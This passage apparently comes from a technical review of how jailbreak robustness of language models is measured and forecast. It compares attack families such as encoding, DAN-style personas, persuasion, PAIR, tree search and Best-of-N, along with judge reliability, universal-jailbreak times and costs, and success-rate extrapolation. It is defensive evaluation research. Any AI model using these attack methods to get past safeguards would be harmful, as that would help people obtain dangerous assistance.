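- Static obfuscation puts each request into six fixed disguises, including Base64, ciphers and a DAN-style persona.
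- Persuasion rewrites the request once, for example by appealing to authority, without seeing any reply.
- Iterative refinement is PAIR, which keeps revising a prompt in response to the model's refusals.
- Tree search develops several versions of a prompt at once, continues with the promising ones and drops the rest.

A language model with its refusals removed wrote the adaptive and persuasive prompts. A scoring model flagged apparent successes, and five judges from different companies reviewed them. Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four judges found the answer harmful. The table gives successes as a share of attempts, counting a whole search on one request as one attempt.

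| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static obfuscation | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The refinement campaigns reached only 38 of the 55 subcategories of harm on Opus 4.8 and 27 on Fable 5, and Franco abandoned the campaign on Fable 5.1 because of its cost.

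Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 in all four families, so a developer who had tested only static obfuscation would have ranked the two correctly but badly underestimated how often other attacks succeed. Tree search succeeded 50 times as often as static obfuscation on Opus 4.8 and nearly 140 times as often on Fable 5. These ratios may overstate the difference, because each request received six static attempts but only one search. Still, the 80 static successes on Opus 4.8 would cover only 1.0% of the requests even if each came from a different request, compared with 8.5% for tree search.

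Pooling the attack families would hide the differences between them. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 1,315 of 66,954 attempts, or 2.0%, but static attacks made up 70% of the attempts. Weighting its four families equally gives an average of 4.8%. Fable 5.1's pooled rate of 8.2% makes it look four times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8, mainly because it wasn't tested on static attacks. On the two families tested on all three models, the success rates were 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1.

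Testing with only tree search, the strongest family, would also have been misleading. Its success rates against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 differed by less than a quarter of a percentage point, well within chance. Persuasion succeeded two and a half times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 4.8. It was nearly as effective as tree search on Fable 5.1, although it needed only one prompt per request.

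#### The changed attacker

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used a newer attacking model, so Fable 5.1 may look weaker partly because the attacker was better. Franco doubts that this explains the whole difference. A better attacker should have improved all attacks by roughly the same factor, but persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, and tree search only 1.7 times as often. On child-safety requests, the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%.

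These arguments are reasonable but not decisive. A persuasion attack has only one attempt, so the attacker's writing skill may matter more than it does in a search that can recover from a poor first prompt. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the question, but Franco has not done this.

The scoring model for tree search also changed. The judges reviewed only the results it flagged, so they could not catch jailbreaks it missed. They confirmed 93.8% of the flagged tree-search results on Fable 5.1 and 54.4% of those on Opus 4.8. The new scorer may therefore have been stricter and missed some real jailbreaks. If so, Fable 5.1 is weaker than its near tie with Opus 4.8 suggests.

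#### Different weaknesses for different harms

The models also failed on different kinds of request. With tree search and persuasion combined, attempts to get help developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time against Opus 4.8 and never against either Fable model. Attempts concerning psychological manipulation succeeded 45.6% of the time against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the most robust overall but the weakest of the three on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded. A test that covers every attack family can therefore still miss a model's main weakness if it leaves out the relevant harm.

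### Refusals mistaken for robustness

Fable 5 often returned empty replies. These can never count as jailbreaks, so Franco also calculated success rates using only the attempts that got a non-empty reply.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that drew a reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
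| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

When only answered attempts are counted, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 nearly disappears under tree search but remains under persuasion. Franco concludes that the tree-search advantage came largely from Fable 5 declining to engage, while the persuasion advantage is a real difference in robustness.

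An empty reply still protects against misuse, so the rate over all attempts better measures how often this attacker succeeded. The rate among answered attempts, 9.74%, is more useful for forecasting, because attackers' success rate could move towards it if they learn to write prompts that Fable 5 answers. The figure is a rough guide, since the prompts Fable 5 left unanswered may have been the most obviously harmful. Franco ran no harmless requests, so the study does not show how much the empty replies would disrupt ordinary use.

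### Known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models

The MLCommons v1.0 benchmark, released in October 2026, tested eight models whose weights anyone can download. Known jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, but the effect varied widely by model. Maple and colleagues found an average increase of about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models and an increase of 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 were safer under attack than without it.

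The rate of unsafe responses also varied widely by attack category. Role-play and templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which ask for the answer inside a set structure, did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding tricks, direct overrides and both kinds of perturbation had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%, slightly higher than the rate for plain requests.

On the Claude models, by contrast, a static family that included role-play almost never worked. The two studies used different prompts and different standards of harm, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. But the gap is too large to assume that a family's success rate on one group of models will apply to another.

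Low success rates for encoding attacks may also be temporary. Maple and colleagues note that a model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer it. A weak model may give a harmless answer because it did not understand the prompt. A more capable successor could understand it and comply, unless its safety training covers that encoding. A developer would have no warning of this from the weak model's score alone.

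#### Why some models were safer under attack

The results do not distinguish between the possible reasons given in the first section: refusal of the packaging, real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, and errors in judging.

Testers could distinguish some of the reasons a jailbreak fails by putting harmless requests inside the same jailbreak. A model that rejects the jailbreak's format would refuse these requests too, a model that cannot follow the prompt would give irrelevant answers, and a robust model would answer properly.

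The pattern did not appear in the previous version of the benchmark, v0.5, where none of the 39 systems scored better under attack than without it, according to MLCommons. The two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the change does not necessarily mean that newer models are more robust.

#### Plain requests as a forecast

In the v1.0 results, a model's handling of plain requests is also a poor predictor of how it responds under attack. The table gives the share of unsafe responses for five of the eleven hazard categories, across all eight models.

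| Hazard category | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The models gave unsafe answers to 3 of 192 plain requests about violent crime, but jailbreaks raised the rate more than tenfold. Across all eleven categories, the rates varied by almost 19 percentage points for plain requests but by only 8 under attack. The rank correlation between the two sets of rates in the full table is about 0.48. Maple and colleagues explain that jailbreaks have the most refusals to bypass for the hazards that models refuse most often.

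One of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B, may have been at a disadvantage because the testers had used it to generate the prompts for one attack and to choose settings for the attacks. They noticed the overlap but kept the model in the test. They calculate that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade.

### Single messages and conversations

All the MLCommons attacks consist of one message. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with longer conversations on 15 commercial models. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% on GPT-5.4. In conversations, the rates rose to 11.16% and 24.68%. GPT-5.4's rate was therefore more than twice Claude's in conversations, although the two were almost the same on single messages.

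For other models the change was larger or went the other way. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning rose by more than 54 percentage points in conversation, but the rates for all three Amazon Nova models fell. For eight of the 15 models, the rates in the two kinds of test differed by more than 15 points. A single-message score therefore cannot be adjusted by a standard amount to estimate how a model will do in conversation.

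Grok 4.1 Fast's conversation rate was 44.83 points lower with reasoning turned on, so a result for a named model may not apply to a product that runs the same model with different settings.

### How the choice of judge changes the result

Every rate above depends on a judge, and judges make two kinds of error. Recall is the share of real jailbreaks that a judge catches. Precision is the share of the answers it flags that really are jailbreaks. Together they determine the rate it reports:

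reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier trained for the task had 0.974 recall and 0.835 precision. Three general language models had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 40% of responses were real jailbreaks, the measured rate would be about 47% with the classifier and about 3% with the lowest-recall judge.

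*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among eight existing judging methods when it applied them to 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, none of which was an outright refusal. People judged 73 of the responses (22%) to be successful jailbreaks, meaning that the model understood the harmful request and answered it completely. The table shows four of the methods and the success rate each would report, calculated from its recall and precision.

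| Judging method | Accuracy | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 29.1% | 98.6% | 92% |
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 80.3% | 84.9% | 35% |
| StrongREJECT | 80.9% | 25.7% | 8% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0% | 0% |

The last method has respectable accuracy even though it caught no jailbreaks, because most of the 330 responses were failed attempts. JailbreakRadar nearly always counts an answer that sounds willing as a jailbreak, whether or not it contains what the attacker asked for. If one defence were scored by StrongREJECT and another by JailbreakRadar, their scores could differ by 84 points even if their answers were identical.

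A judging method's error rate also depends on the language model that applies it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested StrongREJECT on the same 330 responses with a newer model and found an accuracy of 93.0%. The most accurate method in that comparison, at 95.2%, was JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. Huang and colleagues' own method, JailMeter, scored lower than JADES, although they had reported 97.3% for it.

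#### Errors that differ between attack families

A judge that exaggerates some attacks' success more than others' can rank attacks and models incorrectly. Franco's scoring model flagged many weak answers as successes during the PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8. The five judges confirmed only 15.5% of the answers it flagged there, compared with 54.4% for tree search. These shares imply that the scoring model alone would have reported success rates of about 49% for PAIR and 16% for tree search. After review, the rates were 7.66% and 8.52%.

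*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports 6,642 human labels of responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases (22%). On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, the accuracy of other judges was often close to chance. For example, HarmBench's classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

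The judge's errors particularly inflated the success rate of Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, up to thousands of times. More attempts give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a harmful one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards. The study probably overstates how badly judges do in general, because it includes only answers that one judge had already labelled harmful, but those answers determine a reported success rate.

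The choice of judge can also reverse which model appears more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older test in which a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the same attack, a ChatGPT judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Franco's panel of five judges provides a partial check on this problem. Fable 5 ranked safest whether a jailbreak needed one vote or all five. Opus 4.8 had a higher success rate than Fable 5.1 when one vote was enough (10.39% against 9.91%), but a lower one when all five were required (1.37% against 4.11%). One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed only 20.0% of the flagged answers, while the other four confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Changing the judge may therefore reorder models with close results, though a clear lead like Fable 5's can remain.

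#### The error rates of the MLCommons judge

Maple and colleagues checked their automated judge against 859 human-labeled responses. The judge labeled 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. They had tuned it to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, which made false alarms more common.

The judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than on the labelled set, so nobody can use the labelled set to correct the benchmark's scores. If it had flagged 37.9% of safe responses on the benchmark too, even models that never gave an unsafe answer would have scored 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% in the results. The labelled set also contained no examples of two of the attacks, and one person labelled most of it.

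Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough to compare systems, but not to give precise rates. They also warn that its errors may differ between models and attacks. Because of those errors, they did not publish each model's results by hazard or attack category, so readers cannot check whether a model that resisted role-play also resisted wrappers.

### Test prompts that leak into training

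Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them, but they drew all 264 underlying requests from a public practice set. A model trained on those requests might learn to refuse them when they are asked plainly, and perhaps when they are disguised, without getting better at refusing others. MLCommons plans to take future requests from its private set.

Published judges create a similar problem, since a developer can train a model to produce answers that a known judge will pass. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk, a review of benchmarks that found most public ones stop being useful almost immediately. They also mention JBDistill, which generates new prompts for each test, though these may still belong to known attack families.

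Leakage is hard to prove from a score alone, as with the drop that Young found for Qwen3Guard on new prompts.

### Time and cost of finding a universal jailbreak

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team has succeeded against every system it tested. The time needed is therefore more informative than the success rate, which is the same for every model.

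Davies calls a technique a "universal jailbreak" if it reliably gets accurate, harmful information across the many exchanges a complicated task would require. For some models, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly describes a rise from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

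Protection varies by type of harm and by model. Davies gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, which suggests that developers have focused on the hazards they consider most serious. A strong result for biological weapons would therefore be a poor guide to how well a model resists requests for help with fraud. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models were not reliably harder to break.

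The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the lab's testers had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The testers also used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to another system, which the article does not name, until that system gave instructions for making a lethal mixture.

These times are closer to what a determined attacker would face than any success rate on a fixed list, but they depend on the team. Experts who have broken earlier models bring that experience to the next one, so equal times on two successive models could mean the second is harder. A less skilled attacker would need longer, and one with a new idea might need much less time.

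*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announced the test by Timm and colleagues, also reports the cost of a universal jailbreak. It was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found none below an estimated $14,000, though that figure applies only to their fixed attacks.

### Jailbreaks reported in released models

Reports from later in 2026 suggest that both models remained vulnerable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* says that a jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. If so, 1,500 fixed jailbreaks had missed a weakness that somebody else found.

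The same article says that an alleged narrow jailbreak for cyberattacks led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. This appears to be the jailbreak that Anthropic described as potential and non-universal. In Franco's test, tree search and persuasion together succeeded on only 0.28% of cybersecurity attempts against Fable 5. Both claims can be true, because a jailbreak that works on a few particular requests would hardly change an average over hundreds. Judging how serious either is would require knowing which requests the jailbreak worked on and whether the answers gave an attacker real help.

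## Forecasting attack success at larger scale and on new models

A developer who has tried each harmful request 100 times may want to know what would happen with 10,000 attempts or with the next model. Some researchers have made such numerical forecasts and then measured the outcome, which people who report coverage scores rarely do.

### Repeated attempts at a request

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

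1 − (1 − p)^n

because all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1%, the chance of success is about 10% after 100 attempts and 63% after 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent. An adaptive attacker writes each prompt in light of earlier failures, so p changes during the search. Requests also differ in difficulty. If 50 attempts at a request have failed, it is probably one of the harder ones, and the next attempt is less likely to work than average. This is partly why, when Bayoumi and colleagues tested a defended Llama model, ten attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts.

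In an invented example, two sets of requests each have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt. In the first set, every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt. In the second, a tenth of the requests have a 10% chance and the rest are impossible to jailbreak. Testers who tried each request once could not distinguish the two sets, but after 100 attempts at each request, an attacker would have succeeded on about 63% of the first set and 10% of the second.

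Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this effect in data from Best-of-N attacks on 159 HarmBench requests. For any single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average over all requests usually shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by roughly the same factor. This happens because a few requests have a tiny chance of success per attempt and eventually make up nearly all the failures. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Its failures fell faster than a power law because the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, leaving no group of extremely hard ones.

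### Predicting thousands of attempts from 100

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this pattern into a forecast. They make n attempts at each request and fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to the success rates. One of its parameters, α, is smaller when more of the requests are very hard. The forecast for N attempts is then

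share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

For example, if 20% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 10% should remain unbroken after 1,000.

Across twelve combinations of attacker, target model and judge, forecasts of the attack success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12.04 points, because that method treats any request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. The test was fairly easy for six of the combinations, where the true success rate was above 97%. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, the worst by about six points.

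The most successful attack can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text worked less often on the first attempt than strings written by a specially trained model, but had overtaken them by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of requests and the trained model's strings on 75.2%, according to one judge.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, very hard requests are scarcer than a Beta distribution implies, so the share of requests still unbroken falls faster and faster as attempts increase. On two small Qwen models, Biroli's forecasts of this share at up to 10,000 attempts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the method from Feng and colleagues.

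However, Biroli's method did not reduce the amount of testing needed. The fit used 30,000 answers, 300 to each of 100 variants of a request, which was three times as many as in the attack it predicted. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial model.

The number of requests in the test set limits how far anyone can check such a forecast. Biroli used 400. Once an attack has a good chance of breaking all but the hardest request, the measured curve reflects only that one and gives little information about harder requests outside the set.

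A forecast also reproduces its judge's errors. On the same answers, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and the other 0.3%. When people checked the flags for one of the models, 14% of the first judge's and 79% of the second's were correct. The forecasts accurately predicted what either judge would report, whether or not the answers were harmful.

The Beta distribution does not fit every attack. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted a variant of it to a combined attack. The fit gave a success rate of 55.3% at 100 attempts, but they had measured 67.0%, so they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts.

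### Rare failures among many different queries

A widely used model receives many different queries, and a developer may need to know whether any of them will get through. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a team mostly from Anthropic extrapolated from the riskiest queries in a small sample:

1. Take 100 to 1,000 queries and measure each one's probability p of producing the harmful answer, even if it is tiny.
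2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the riskiest query in a much larger set.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a p of 10^−6 and the riskiest in a thousand has a p of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes it will shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should then have a p of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

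The researchers tested this with requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the forecasts covered sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. A minority of very large errors must have raised the forecasts' average, because 72% of them were within a factor of ten. Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

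The direction of the errors matters too, since a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while the baseline did so 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

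They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when a model answers up to 500,000 queries once each. This chance can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one. Forecasts from samples of 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

All these tests drew the sample and the larger set from the same source. Jones and colleagues also assumed that attackers do not adapt, though they acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model.

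### Predicting a new model from similar ones

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict a new model's attack success rate from the results of models that others have already tested. They send the same few prompts to every model, convert the answers to lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and place models with similar answers close together on a map. They then combine a prediction based on the new model's position on the map with the attack success rate they measured on those few prompts.

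They collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers and used 79 for prediction. In each of 200 random splits, they fitted the method to 50 models and tested it on the other 29. They were predicting the success rate on all 2,622 prompts in their collection, about a tenth of which were harmless.

The baselines were the average of the 50 known models, the average for the same provider, the success rate on the few prompts alone, and a Rasch model, which estimates a model's general susceptibility from its responses to prompts that often or rarely succeed against other models. With five prompts, the Rasch model's average error was 12.5 percentage points. Combining it with the map and the measured rate reduced the error to 10.8 points.

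The map was useful mainly when testing was very limited. Adding it to the measured success rate reduced the average error by 5.2 points with five prompts, but by only 0.3 points with 50.

Helm and colleagues grouped prompts by hazard, such as fraud or hate speech, and took them all from the final messages of one collection of multi-turn attacks. They did not withhold any attack family. Models' answers to one category helped predict attack success rates in the others, and harmless prompts predicted them about as well as a typical harmful category did. This suggests that models have a general tendency to comply or refuse across hazards, but it is not evidence about new jailbreak methods.

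The random splits also made the task easier than forecasting results for a future model. The collection includes three versions of GPT-4o, for example, so the method could often predict one version's results from another's. Fitting the method to older models and testing it on newer ones would be closer to the problem a developer faces.

### The capability gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) forecast attack success from the capabilities of the attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 models and used them as attackers in more than 600 pairings with 29 targets. Each attacker made up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests, using four known methods, including PAIR, tree search and persuasion.

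They measured capability by the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. With logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), their median curve is

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × (logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)) − 0.79

When attacker and target have equal scores, the success rate is about 31%. The paper's forecast for human red-teaming treats a person as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. On this curve, that person would succeed on 64% of requests against a model scoring 80%, but on only 11% against a model scoring 95%. The paper concludes that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve.

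In one test of the relationship on new models, a curve fitted to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for advanced reasoning models from Google and OpenAI, which were not used to fit it. But four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability predicted, and the researchers left them out of the general forecast.

Nobody seems to have checked the forecast directly on models released in 2026, and the indirect evidence is mixed. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute have needed increasing time to jailbreak some newer models, which fits a decline in human effectiveness, though they were still succeeding. The institute also found that capability explains little of the variation in resistance, which fits less well. That finding may still be compatible with the curve, because Panfilov and colleagues gave every target the same protective system prompt and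 included some very weak models, while commercial systems differ greatly in their safeguards.

Attackers may also have improved in ways that a general capability score doesn't measure. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) found that reasoning models given only an instruction to attack could jailbreak weaker models and sometimes models of their own generation. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, gives the overall success rate in that work as 97.14%. The survey also describes specially trained attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbroke much larger models.

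Panfilov and colleagues warned that their curve might not capture such training, though they noted that trained attackers often did poorly against newer targets. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more recent model, trained through self-play, that had some success against every model it trained against. The paper's tests include stealing data from a coding agent, which is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking.

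### What the forecasts hold fixed

Each method extrapolates one variable, such as the number of attempts or the set of models, and keeps the kind of attack the same. Feng and colleagues say their fitted values apply only to one combination of attacker, target, judge and requests. The forecast for human red-teamers assumes the four attack methods remain representative, but Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger methods shifted the curve in the attacker's favour.

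An attack success rate estimates a quantity that Chouldechova and colleagues define partly by a distribution over attacks. More attempts drawn from that distribution make the estimate more precise, but a new family of jailbreaks changes the distribution.

Suppose a known family succeeds against a request once in 10,000 attempts. The formula gives it about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A new family that works one time in twenty would have a 99% chance over the same number of attempts, and no number of failures with the old family could have revealed this. The Good-Turing estimate could not have revealed it either, because it covers only how often new families appear.

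Once someone has found a new jailbreak family, the forecasting methods become useful again. A developer could try a technique from that family 100 times on each request and estimate how likely an attacker would be to succeed within 1,000 attempts, provided the attacker repeats the technique without adapting it.
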